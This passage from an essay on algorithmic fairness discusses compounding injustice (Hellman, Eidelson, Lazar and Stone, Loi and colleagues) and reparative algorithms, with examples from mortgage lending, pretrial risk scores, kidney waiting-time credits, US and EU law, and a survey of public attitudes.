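Hellman's clearest case is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. A life insurer charges her more because abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so the abuse costs her money as well as harming her physically and emotionally. In another case, Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because her school received an unjustly small share of public funds. An employer rejects her for her lack of skill and may know nothing about her school. Hellman thinks the rejection still compounds the injustice, because the employer chooses the hiring criteria and Aliyah's weak skills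 are a direct effect of the unjust funding.

Machine learning can make compounding harder to avoid. Suppose Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him. A lender knows that using salary works against black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and settles on credit history, health and marital status. But low pay can damage a person's credit and chances of marrying, and the stress of discrimination can damage health. The new predictors may therefore reflect the same injustice as salary.

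Other considerations can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. Hellman gives the example of someone whose partner is abusive because he was abused himself. Leaving him would add to the harm he has already suffered, but the danger of staying matters more. In hiring and lending, she accepts that her principle may help only applicants just below the cutoff.

Hellman distinguishes her principle from a duty to compensate, and in the training programme the two benefit different people. The compensatory division of 36 and 24 gives four more places to members of B who qualified despite past exclusion. Hellman's principle applies to the ten whom exclusion kept from qualifying, because staff would be rejecting them for lacking what the injustice denied them. It gives staff a reason to discount the missing qualification but does not determine how many of the ten to admit.

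### Eidelson's critique

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that Hellman's cases are persuasive for other reasons. Amy is badly off through no fault of her own, and many people think it is worse to burden someone like that, but this would be just as true if she had an illness. An insurer that treats abuse as one more variable may also seem to accept the abuse, especially if victims already suspect that powerful people do not take it seriously.

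Eidelson then describes cases without that second feature. In one, a prison grants early release according to a personality test that predicts violence. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse affected his personality, but the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as any other who is equally badly off, responsible for his circumstances and dangerous. In another case, a company opens a branch wherever demand is unmet, and one such neighbourhood has a shop struggling after a robbery. Waiting for the shop to recover would be charity, and its owner has no right to it.

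Aliyah's employer is in the same position as the prison, because it would also want skilled workers in a just society. According to Eidelson, Hellman replied that such decisions still involve a wrong, and that their intuitions may simply differ on this point.

The central disagreement is whether Aliyah has a stronger claim on the employer than an equally unskilled applicant whose schooling was interrupted by illness. Eidelson's argument implies that she does not. Hellman does not rule out a reason to avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice. She considers a prisoner named Brett, whose father and brother are in prison, and asks whether a parole board should count their imprisonment against him. But if misfortune counts as much as injustice, her principle becomes hard to distinguish from a general priority for people who are badly off.

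### Patterned inequality

Eidelson himself objects to accurate selection because of its future effects. He calls an inequality *patterned* when it follows a socially important trait such as race or sex, and argues that patterned inequalities do more harm than equally large ones spread at random. Employers come to treat race as a sign of lower skill, so members of the disadvantaged group have less reason to acquire skills, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Segregation adds to the harm because people with few opportunities live among others in the same position. If the group is stigmatized, the wider society may also punish its members where it would otherwise show sympathy.

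Selecting the best candidates reproduces the pattern of disadvantage even when every judgment is correct. Prediction adds to the disadvantage because members of a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with people who succeeded in the past, so they look less promising than they are. The training programme's poor predictor is an extreme case. Choosing the applicants with the highest estimates admits nobody from group B, although 30 of the group's members are qualified.

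Eidelson writes that the case for reducing the pattern would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently. The objection also covers some practices that Hellman's principle does not, such as an unnecessary height requirement for prison guards that disproportionately excludes women. Women are shorter on average for biological reasons, so the rule compounds no earlier wrong.

Someone who accepts Eidelson's view has to estimate the future effects of a decision, not how many members of B would have qualified without past exclusion. Eidelson points out that a bank might leave black borrowers worse off by relaxing its mortgage criteria. Suppose ten more get a loan, six repay and four lose their homes. If a foreclosure does twice as much harm as a successful loan does good, the change is a net loss, and Eidelson's view would favour the stricter criteria. Such forecasts are difficult. *Algorithmic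 fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* argues that standard fairness methods, applied naively to correct an injustice, can just as easily cause one once a system is in use.

### Predictive justice

Hellman and Eidelson both judge what institutions do with predictions, whereas Lazar and Stone apply a principle of justice to the model itself. By their principle, a model is unjust if an available change would improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing it for systematically advantaged ones.

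Lazar and Stone judge the model separately because the tools people use to understand the world, from sensors to medical research, tend to work better for those who are already better off. Designers treat the advantaged group as normal and optimise for it. This practice results from background injustice and helps to maintain it, whatever decision follows from a particular prediction. Lazar and Stone therefore give a backward-looking reason to improve performance for disadvantaged groups, to remedy past neglect, and a forward-looking one, to avoid supporting the assumptions that keep the injustice going.

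*On the Site of Predictive Justice* relates this view to a debate in philosophy about whether a belief can wrong someone, as when a guest at an event assumes that a non-white person cannot be another guest. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* denies that the belief itself can wrong anyone. Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, holds that beliefs can wrong people but degrees of confidence cannot. A risk score is closer to a degree of confidence, so neither position supports the idea that a score by itself wrongs a defendant. Predictive justice does not depend on that idea, because even someone who denies that beliefs can wrong people can accept that people owe one another care in gathering evidence, and developers decide how much effort to put into data about each group.

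On Lazar and Stone's view, the same gap in performance is more troubling, and the duty to reduce it more urgent, where background injustice is deeper. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical model used in two societies. The model makes more errors about the disadvantaged group in both, by the same margin, but one society treats that group much more unjustly. A gap is also more serious if it comes from unjust treatment than if it is an innocent statistical effect. For example, if most members of group A are clearly good or bad risks and most members of group B have risks near 50%, even the best predictor will make more mistakes about B. A powerful organisation that endorses an unjust model also does a greater wrong than a small contractor that does the same.

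### Is six points for five disproportionate?

Model P in the earlier comparison is 96% accurate for A and 80% for B, while model Q is 90% accurate for A and 85% for B. Suppose B is the disadvantaged group. Moving from P to Q raises accuracy by five points for B and lowers it by six points for A, so A loses 1.2 points for each point B gains. P is unjust if that loss is proportionate. Q satisfies the principle either way, because no available model is more accurate for B.

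Maximin also favours Q, but it would still do so if A were the disadvantaged group. In that case, Lazar and Stone's principle could favour P, since A would gain six points in the move from Q to P and B would lose only five.

The principle does not specify how much more performance for one group should count than performance for the other. B's gain outweighs A's loss only if background injustice makes performance for B count more than 1.2 times as much as performance for A, so the two imagined societies could rank the same two models in opposite orders.

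Settling the matter would also require finding out why P is less accurate for B. If developers collected little data on B, the underperformance is avoidable and the case for Q is stronger. Better data might produce a third model with accuracies of 96% for A and 82% for B. P would then be unjust however we weigh gains for B against losses for A, because B could gain without A losing anything.

The consequences of errors also matter. If P is exam invigilation software, and mistakes about B are usually false accusations of cheating while the extra mistakes about A would mostly be failures to catch cheating, a loss of six points for A may be easy to justify. Group sizes complicate the comparison. If A has 9,000 people and B has 1,000, Q makes 540 more mistakes about A and only 50 fewer about B. The principle concerns performance for groups, which suggests comparing percentages, but nearly 11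 extra mistakes for each one avoided is a serious drawback even if the percentages look proportionate.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi and colleagues think that none of these views explains why predictive policing seems less fair than a system that responds to reported crimes. The predictive system uses historical crime data to predict where crime will happen, and sends extra patrols there in advance. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area. Both systems send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more mistaken stops and arrests.

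Error rates do not fully explain this. Even if a city demanded stronger evidence before sending patrols on the basis of historical data, so that both systems had the same false positive rate, Loi and colleagues think the predictive system would still seem worse. They argue that both systems violate Hellman's principle, because each adds the harms of policing to earlier injustice. Lazar and Stone's principle does not distinguish between them either, since both operate in the same unjust society.

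The difference, according to Loi and colleagues, is that the historical data are informative only because of structural injustice, meaning lasting social arrangements that put a group at an unjust disadvantage. They propose a test with four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Determine whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
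3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative there.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

In their example, a neighbourhood's past crime predicts future crime because of a chain of causes that starts with redlining, the practice of marking mostly minority neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages, and leads through segregation, underfunded schools and a lack of jobs to concentrated poverty. Without the early causes, location would probably be little help to police in predicting crime, so the data fail the test. Camera footage passes because it depends on optics. Historical data about a busy railway station also pass, since crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too.

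Officials may still use evidence that fails the test, but they should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrain people. The test also does not address how harm is distributed. If the two systems lead to the same number of mistaken stops in the same neighbourhood, its residents bear the same burden, and Eidelson's objection to patterned inequality applies equally to both systems.

### Punitive and supportive uses

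Loi and colleagues apply the test to an algorithm that predicts who will benefit from a scarce drug, and consider three reasons why a patient might benefit less:

| Reason for the lower benefit | Result of the test | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant that affects how the body processes the drug | Passes | Allocate by expected benefit |
| Diabetes, which is more common in a group because of injustice | Passes | Allocate by expected benefit and address the causes of diabetes |
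| Unstable housing, which makes it hard to store the drug or attend appointments | Fails | Provide the drug along with housing or transport assistance |

Diabetes passes the test even though injustice helped to cause it, because the drug would also work less well in diabetic patients in a just world. Loi and colleagues accept that refusing the drug to either the diabetic patient or the patient with unstable housing compounds an injustice. But practical help would make the drug work for the patient with unstable housing, whereas giving the drug to the diabetic patient would not make it work.

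The test therefore has the opposite implication when the response is supportive. If injustice has put a minority community at higher risk of diabetes, the injustice is an extra reason to use the prediction to offer preventive care. A city could likewise use historical crime data to decide where to install street lighting or fund community mediation. Mayson had already recommended responding to risk with support, but she applies this to any risk officials can measure reliably, whether or not injustice is what makes the evidence informative.

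The housing case is convincing, but perhaps not because of the test. A patient who misses appointments because a flood destroyed the road also needs transport, and providing it would work just as well. The history of injustice matters mainly when there isn't enough help for both patients and someone must decide whose claim is stronger.

Scarcity also makes it harder to separate support from punishment, because giving a dose to one patient means refusing it to another. Di Bello and Gong, in *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, classify rejecting a loan application as a punitive or coercive decision, but a lender could say it only declined to offer support.

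### Can anyone know what a just world would be like?

Loi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe a world without redlining, but argue that reasonable confidence about it is enough. In such a world, witnesses would almost certainly still see and report suspects, while a postcode would probably stop predicting who repays a loan. An analyst has to judge only whether a connection would survive, which requires much less knowledge than compensation in the training programme, which depends on how many people would have qualified.

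It can be hard even to judge whether a feature would still be predictive without past injustice. Eidelson thinks criminal records would surely predict reoffending even if no earlier injustice had affected who gets one. Loi and colleagues think the connection could well disappear, because the pressures that lead people to reoffend may be unjust and because discriminatory policing affects who gets a record. Since COMPAS uses prior arrests, its result under the test depends partly on who is right.

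Past injustice may also explain only part of a record's predictive value. Suppose 50% of people with a record are arrested again, compared with 20% of people without one, and in a just society the figures would be 30% and 20%. The record would still be informative, but only a third as much. A pass-or-fail test for evidence gives no guidance on such a case, although a court could reasonably give the record less weight.

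Hellman's argument requires knowing only whether injustice caused the present facts. She thinks the best available evidence is enough, and that the reason against acting on those facts grows stronger as the causal link becomes more probable. But Di Bello and Gong point out that some differences between groups come from preferences or priorities rather than injustice. In their simulation, false loan rejections could fall more heavily on either the group with more defaults or the group with fewer, so a gap in error rates is not a reliable sign of which group has suffered injustice.

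The philosopher Renée Jorgensen reaches a similar conclusion about law enforcement without relying on an imagined world. She argues that people are entitled to know in advance which facts will count against them and to be able to avoid those facts by their own actions. This rules out treating unchosen traits and signs of distributive injustice as evidence of law-breaking.

### Would every prediction fail?

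Another objection is that injustice has shaped society so thoroughly that removing its influence would leave no evidence to use. Loi and colleagues answer that the optics of a camera and the chemistry of a drug do not depend on redlining. The reply works for those examples, but risk scores for courts and banks rely mainly on facts such as employment and address. Loi and colleagues accept that COMPAS, as it stands, probably fails their test. They suggest instead a tool that considers only details of the case, such as the severity of the offence, credible threats and statements about fleeing, but they do not test how well it would predict. If it were much less accurate, courts would detain more harmless people or release more dangerous ones, and some of the harm would fall on the neighbourhoods that the test is meant to protect.

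The worry about Hellman's principle is that nearly every decision about a disadvantaged group would compound some injustice. That would not make the principle useless, since it only adds a reason to weigh against others. But if the reason applied equally to everyone in the group, it would not distinguish between them, and would work like the fixed allowance *k* that Darlington proposed in 1971 to add for a whole group.

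Predictive justice avoids this problem because Lazar and Stone compare a model only with the available alternatives. If there is only one disadvantaged group, the available model that works best for that group always meets their condition.

### Responsibility for somebody else's wrong

A lender or employer can also object that it did not cause the injustice. This defence is weak for a public body. Hellman attributes Aliyah's poor schooling to the state, so a state agency that rejected her for lack of skill would be penalising her for the effects of the state's own wrong. The defence is also weak for a developer whose model underperforms because of its own choices of data and design.

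Private companies have a better case. Hellman replies that although the insurer is not responsible for the abuse, it is responsible for whether its prices add to Amy's harm. Eidelson's example of the robbed shop suggests that adding to the harm is not enough to make the prices wrong, because many innocent choices worsen the effects of someone else's wrong. The cost to the company matters too. Suppose one customer in 100 is an abuse victim whose risk justifies a premium of $900, while everyone else's justifies $300. Charging everybody the same would cost $306 each. Most customers would barely notice the extra $6, but an insurer acting alone could lose them to a rival charging $300 and be left with the customers who cost it most. Hellman therefore thinks a law that binds all insurers may be necessary, and many US states have passed one.

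## Algorithms that compensate for past disadvantage, 2020 to 2026

When a law stops every insurer from charging abuse victims more, all customers share the cost of harm that the abusers caused. Since 2020, researchers have proposed building this kind of redress into algorithms. An *affirmative algorithm* deliberately gives priority to members of historically disadvantaged groups, usually by adjusting their scores or the cutoffs they must meet. Other proposals do not change the scores, and instead use a model to estimate how much it would cost to repair past harm.

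### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, object to what they call algorithmic idealism, the habit of designing models as if society already rewarded merit and the only problems were prejudiced people and faulty statistics. They want developers to direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically denied them, especially those who face several disadvantages at once, such as poor Black men in the criminal justice system.

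The main hiring example in *Algorithmic Reparation* is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. Amazon removed gender from the data but trained the tool on ten years of its own hiring, which had favoured men. By 2015 the tool was giving lower scores to applicants who had attended a women's college or belonged to a women's organisation, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. A reparative version would record gender and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. If that proved impossible, the paper recommends keeping machine learning out of hiring decisions.

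Part of such a boost would correct the tool's error, and anything beyond that would be compensation. The proposal does not set the size of the boost or an end date, and its suggestions for COMPAS are similarly open-ended. Courts would require a higher score before treating a Black defendant as high risk, make bail and parole easier to get, and adjust the statistics for overpolicing. Professional archivists would help select the training data, and the communities affected would help design the systems.

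Legal claims for reparations usually require an identifiable wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. Davis and colleagues drop this requirement because structural injustice works through many institutions. They can therefore apply the idea to almost any model, but they lose the usual way of deciding who owes reparations and how much. Aurora Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what counts as reparations. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, extend the proposal to the ethics of algorithms in general and make repair the goal instead of fairness.

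### The price of a mortgage

In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) quantified one form of compensation. They first looked for lasting effects of maps that a US federal agency drew in the late 1930s to grade neighbourhoods from A to D by lending risk. They compared D neighbourhoods with similar ones nearby that had better grades. In the 1940s, the expected ten-year return on a home was 16 to 20 percentage points lower in the D neighbourhoods. Unrecorded differences between the neighbourhoods could explain part of this gap, and historians dispute how far the maps guided lenders.

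Their second study estimates what it would take for Black applicants to get a mortgage at a good ("prime") interest rate today. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on 2020 mortgage records to predict who gets a prime loan, leaving out race and gender because lenders usually may not use them.
2. For each Black applicant the model turns down, find a reduction in the loan (relative to the home's value) or in debt payments (relative to income) that would change the result.
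3. Convert that reduction into money.

An applicant who wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home has a loan-to-value ratio of 85%. If the model would approve a ratio of 80%, the applicant needs another $5,000 to qualify. The model is therefore used to estimate the cost of a policy that a government might adopt, not to decide anyone's loan.

| | Conventional loans | Federally insured (FHA) loans |
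|---|---|---|
| Black applicants the model turns down | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Those whom money could help | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total down-payment help | $891 million | None |
| Total debt relief per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Average down-payment help | $41,256 | None |
| Average debt relief per month | $205 | $578 |

Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 21,600 of the conventional applicants need a down payment and about 17,600 need debt relief. Down payments make no difference for FHA loans, which require only 3.5% of the price upfront.

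So and colleagues used the method to test a reparations programme in Evanston, Illinois. The city offers $25,000 for housing to Black people who lived there, or whose ancestors did, between 1919 and the late 1960s. In the surrounding county, the model turned down 1,843 Black applicants for conventional loans. A $25,000 down payment would reverse the decision for 500 of them, or 27%. Spending the same sum on debt payments over two years would reverse the decision for 67% of those the model turned down for FHA loans.

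The estimates are limited because the records contain no credit scores, lenders use different models, and two years of payments may not clear a debt. The records also omit people who never applied because they expected a refusal, which is why So and colleagues treat their figures as a minimum. The method measures the cost of getting a loan now, which may differ greatly from the loss that past discrimination caused. In 2019 the median white household had about $184,000 in wealth and the median Black household about $23,000. That gap of $161,000 is almost four times the average down-payment grant, though housing discrimination is not the only cause of the gap.

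A down-payment grant has one clear advantage over a lower cutoff because it reduces what the borrower owes. In Eidelson's example, a bank that relaxes its criteria may leave black borrowers worse off through foreclosures. Some grant recipients might still lose their homes, as So and colleagues accept, because the grant does nothing about insecure jobs or later payments. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) also models lending in an unjust society, and recommends judging remedies by whether they improve people's material circumstances.

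### Lower risk scores

Marilyn Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, proposes lowering the risk scores of Black defendants when courts decide whom to detain before trial. In neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail or prison, each further detention does more damage. Children lose contact with parents, residents lose connections that help them find work, and the public associates the whole group with crime. Even if a tool wrongly flags 20% of the harmless defendants in each racial group, its mistakes therefore do more harm to Black communities. Zhang bases the proposal on relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members can treat one another as equals.

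Overpolicing is a separate reason to lower a score. If a defendant has a 30% predicted risk of arrest and ten points of that reflect heavier policing, lowering the score to 20% corrects a measurement error. Zhang would go further, perhaps to 15%, and would lower the score even if the arrest data were unbiased. The extra five-point reduction deliberately makes the prediction less accurate to prevent detentions that do unusual harm.

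Lower scores would lead courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes. Zhang replies that most of these crimes are minor, citing Washington, D.C., where only 1% of defendants released before trial committed a violent crime. Detention can also lead to crime later. A 2018 study followed defendants for two years and found that those held for at least three days were more likely to be rearrested than those released sooner, even after controlling for their initial risk. But the 1% figure covers people whom courts had already chosen to release. The additional people released under lower scores would probably be riskier, and because most crime occurs within racial groups, as Mayson points out, many of their victims would be Black.

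Zhang leaves the size of the adjustment to each jurisdiction. In practice, it would work like the extra weight Leben gave to mistaken detentions of Black prisoners. The proposal responds to present harm more than it compensates for past wrongs. Its argument implies that the adjustment would lose its purpose once detention no longer does extra harm in Black neighbourhoods, and Zhang accepts that other communities with high incarceration rates might qualify too.

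### Repaying twelve places

In the training programme, group B would have had 40 qualified applicants instead of 30 without past exclusion, so compensation entitles it to 24 of the 60 places. If the programme gave B only 20 places in each of three rounds, it would owe B 12 places. Repaying this debt entirely in the fourth round would give B 24 + 12 = 36 places and leave A with 24.

B's share is now larger than A's, although the groups are the same size and A has twice as many qualified applicants. Over the four rounds, B has received 96 places and A 144, an average of exactly the 24 and 36 a round that compensation required. An auditor who looked only at the fourth round would miss this and see a large bias against A.

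But B has only 30 qualified applicants in the fourth round, so six of its places go to people who are not qualified. Every qualified member of B gets a place, compared with 40% of the qualified members of A. Accuracy is 94% for B and 64% for A, and the number of qualified trainees falls from 60 to 54. Paying in instalments avoids part of this cost:

| Repayment | B's places in rounds 4, 5 and 6 | Unqualified people admitted |
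|---|---|---|
| All at once | 36, 24, 24 | 6 |
| Over two rounds | 30, 30, 24 | 0 |
| Over three rounds | 28, 28, 28 | 0 |

All three schedules give B 84 places, but people who have already waited may object to waiting longer. The programme could also offer the 12 places to earlier applicants. It turned away 30 qualified members of B, ten in each of the first three rounds. Nobody can tell which 12 of them would have got in, but a lottery among the 30 would give all 12 places to qualified people the programme had refused.

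The programme has to stop repaying B at some point, whichever schedule it chooses. If it kept giving B 36 places, B would be 24 places ahead by the end of the sixth round, twice the original debt, and A would have its own claim to compensation. The ordinary allowance for past exclusion needs a separate end point, which comes when 40 members of B are qualified, because a proportional division then gives B 24 places without the allowance. A developer who adds points to B's scores without recording the debt cannot tell when either end point has been reached.

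### Waiting time for a kidney

American transplant programmes have compensated Black patients for a disadvantage caused by formulas that estimate kidney function. Patients on the national kidney waiting list gain priority the longer they wait. They can start to accumulate waiting time when their eGFR, an estimate of kidney function from a blood test, falls to 20 or below. Some formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result, age and sex. A Black patient whose estimate was 21 with this adjustment, but would have been 18 without it, had to wait for the disease to get worse before starting to accumulate time.

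The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the kidney waiting list, banned the race-adjusted formulas in July 2022. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late, so from January 2023 OPTN required every kidney programme to find these patients and apply for waiting-time credit for them, as UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* explains. According to SRTR, the US registry of transplant data, the programme must document that on an earlier date the patient's estimated kidney function was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then starts from that date. Good Morning America reported on one patient whose start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

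In the first six months, programmes completed 6,103 credits, and 491 of the credited patients received a kidney from a deceased donor, according to OPTN's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification 1 Year Race Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report* (2023). By June 2025, 21,119 patients had gained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues cited in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*. The median credit was 1.7 years, but the average works out at 2.4 because some patients had lost far more time than others.

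The study also linked the policy to more transplants for Black patients. Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants* gives the increase as 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for other patients. Other patients may still have received fewer transplants, because a small loss spread over a large group would be hard to detect. Black patients made up 31% of the candidates in the study, so if every additional kidney would otherwise have gone to one of the other patients, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000.

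The repair was unusually simple because the formula was a clinical equation, not a machine learning model. Staff could put the same blood test into the formula with and without the adjustment and find the date on which the patient should have qualified. They did not have to estimate what would have happened without slavery or redlining. A developer could attempt something similar with a machine learning model by rerunning old applications through a corrected version, but only if the applications and the original model had been kept.

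Even here, missing records kept many eligible patients from receiving a credit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 received one. Of the other 165, the hospital lacked the necessary laboratory records for 104, 26 had left the list, 26 had already received a transplant and nine had died.

### Who benefits and who pays

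Critics often object that compensation by group helps the wrong people. An adjustment based only on race gives a recent immigrant the same advantage as someone whose grandparents could not get a mortgage because of redlining. The kidney credits largely avoid this problem by requiring evidence about each patient. But stricter evidence requirements exclude more victims, such as the 104 patients with missing records. Evanston's test of ancestry and residence is a compromise, since it ties the payment to a place and period of discrimination without requiring each family to prove its loss. For a model that scores millions of people, the choice depends on which mistake does more harm. Mistakenly releasing someone from custody may put somebody in danger, for example, while a mistaken grant costs money.

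The burden can also fall on people who did nothing wrong. In the fourth round, A gets 12 fewer places than its usual compensatory share. The rejected applicants did not take part in the earlier rounds, and the members of A who gained from those rounds keep their training. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) replies to complaints about preferential treatment in general that they ignore who had access to opportunities before. That is a good answer to anyone who treats the existing division as neutral, but it doesn't explain why these 12 applicants should bear the loss instead of the programme that made the mistake. If the programme can pay for 12 more places, it can admit 36 people from each group. So and colleagues' grants also avoid shifting the loss to others, because taxpayers fund them and no other borrower has to lose a loan. This solution isn't available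 for kidneys while donors are scarce.

Compensation may also reinforce a stereotype. If B's 36 trainees include six who are unqualified, more of them will fail, and employers may come to doubt all 36. Instalments or the lottery among earlier applicants would remove this cause, since everyone admitted would be qualified. How an institution explains its decision may also matter. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) draws on the philosopher Margaret Walker, who holds that repair requires those responsible to acknowledge the wrong and to affirm that the victims deserve redress. An institution does both when it writes to tell a patient that she lost four years because of a faulty formula. If it secretly raises an applicant's score, it does neither, and colleagues who suspect a boost may assume that she could not have succeeded without it.

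Walker's account also raises a problem for private companies, because a company that played no part in a wrong cannot acknowledge it as its own. *Algorithmic Reparation* answers that automated systems cannot be neutral, because they reinforce existing inequality unless somebody designs them to reduce it. This makes a lender responsible for the effects of its model, but not for repairing all of the past harm, much of which arose from government policy.

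Companies seldom pay even for harm that their own systems cause. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 reported incidents in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. The organisation responsible issued a statement in 51% of them, but only 15% led to any remedy, and compensation was mentioned in 6%. The reports come mainly from the news, so they may miss private settlements.

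It can also be unclear who is responsible for a single formula. A proposed class action accuses UNOS, the organisation that has run the transplant network, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race-adjusted calculation. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports UNOS's defence that network policy did not specify how hospitals should calculate the scores.

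### The law in the United States and Europe

US law also takes into account who caused the disadvantage. In 2020 the legal scholars Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned, in *The Legal Grounds for Fairness as Awareness*, that courts might treat many fairness methods as affirmative action. Case law on university admissions offered a poor defence, because the Supreme Court had already forbidden fixed numerical bonuses for race, and algorithms work with numbers. Ho and Xiang looked instead to cases about government contracts, which allow a public body to use numerical preferences if it has strong evidence that it contributed to past discrimination and matches the remedy to its contribution.

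Under this approach, the reason for B's shortfall matters. If the programme's own biased records had hidden ten qualified members of B in every round, it would have a specific wrong to correct. If other institutions had shut those ten people out of school, the programme would have a much weaker case for compensating B, although the arithmetic is the same.

In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It objected, among other things, that the programmes had no measurable goals or meaningful end point. It still recognised an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that had broken the law. The ruling therefore leaves some room for Ho and Xiang's approach but is a serious obstacle to open-ended priority. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making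 Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues think that an algorithm that prefers members of marginalised groups among similar candidates would now probably be illegal in the United States.

The 1991 law that ended race-norming forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. The reparative version of Amazon's tool would probably violate this law if a court counted the tool as a test. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that members of majority groups who sue for job discrimination do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

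Developers have more freedom to consider race while building a model than to give people points for it. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) argues that a model is not neutral even before anyone takes race into account, because its designers have already chosen its data and target. Developers can check whether a hiring model works equally well for every group, and collect better data if it does not, without favouring any applicant. Local Housing Solutions' *Legal Frameworks to Address Racial Disparities* (2022) makes a similar distinction in housing, between policies that explicitly rely on race and race-neutral ones. Shelterforce reports that fair housing laws have hindered cities that want to repair past racial discrimination.

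A city could instead offer down payments to everyone with little family wealth. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* documents that several Supreme Court justices have recommended race-neutral alternatives for university admissions. But if 40 of every 100 eligible applicants are Black and all need the same sum, the program would cost two and a half times as much as one for the Black applicants alone. The other 60 would also get help they need, which is a benefit on most theories of justice but is not reparation.

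Disparate-impact law puts pressure on employers to avoid unequal results by letting people challenge neutral practices that produce them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of this law low priority and to eliminate its use as far as possible. The federal employment agency, the EEOC, then told staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Department of Justice repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

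An executive order cannot repeal disparate impact law, however, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Workers can still sue without the government's help. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to proceed as a group with a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged older people. An employer may therefore still have to defend a model's unequal results in court, while directly adjusting scores by race could bring a lawsuit from the applicants who lose by it.

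European Union law allows more of what it calls positive action. Lima and colleagues suggest that the law might permit some affirmative algorithms, because it takes existing and historical disadvantages into account. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1995 that an employer could not automatically prefer women to equally qualified men. In 1997 it accepted a preference that allowed exceptions for individual candidates. An algorithm that gives everyone in a group the same bonus looks more like the rule the court rejected, unless staff can and do depart from its recommendations.

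### Public attitudes

Lima and colleagues tested what people think of such systems in two experiments with 1,193 US residents. In the first, 598 participants read about an algorithm that recommends applicants for job interviews. In the second, 595 read about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Participants saw one of four versions:

- The affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend people from historically marginalised groups than similar people from other groups.
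- The discriminatory algorithm did the same for historically privileged groups.
- The fair algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group.
- The control version did not mention groups.

Some participants rated the fairness of hiring or bail decisions in their country before reading about the algorithm. Others first read an explanation of how these decisions had disadvantaged some groups, and the rest did neither. Everyone then rated the algorithm's fairness, objectivity and trustworthiness, and said how much they supported it.

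Participants rated the fair algorithm highest in both experiments. In the hiring experiment, they preferred the affirmative version to the discriminatory one, but rated it less fair and less objective than the control. In the bail experiment, they rated the affirmative and discriminatory versions about equally badly. Reading about past injustice made no significant difference in either experiment.

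In hiring, opinions of the affirmative algorithm varied significantly with participants' politics but not with their race. More liberal participants trusted and supported it more. Lima and colleagues report that liberals viewed it as favourably as the fair algorithm, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the discriminatory one. For bail, politics made no statistically significant difference, but non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm higher than white participants did on all four measures. The interactions with politics and race were modest, accounting for about 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings, on the measure the experiments used, compared with 14% to 24% for the type of algorithm.

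Lima and colleagues think people disagree partly because they have different groups in mind. The descriptions named no groups, so participants decided for themselves who was marginalised. In the hiring experiment, liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women, people on low incomes and LGBTQ+ people. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. These findings fit the explanation but do not prove it, because the experiments did not manipulate participants' beliefs about who is marginalised.

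The affirmative algorithm described to participants was also mild. It favoured marginalised people over others with similar qualifications or criminal records, much like a tie-break. Participants did not consider a repayment that admits six unqualified people, or a credit for time that a particular patient lost because of a faulty formula. People who reject a general preference might well accept the credit, because it requires a blood test and a date but no agreement about which groups are marginalised.

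## Languages, images and preferences in generative models, 2020 to 2026

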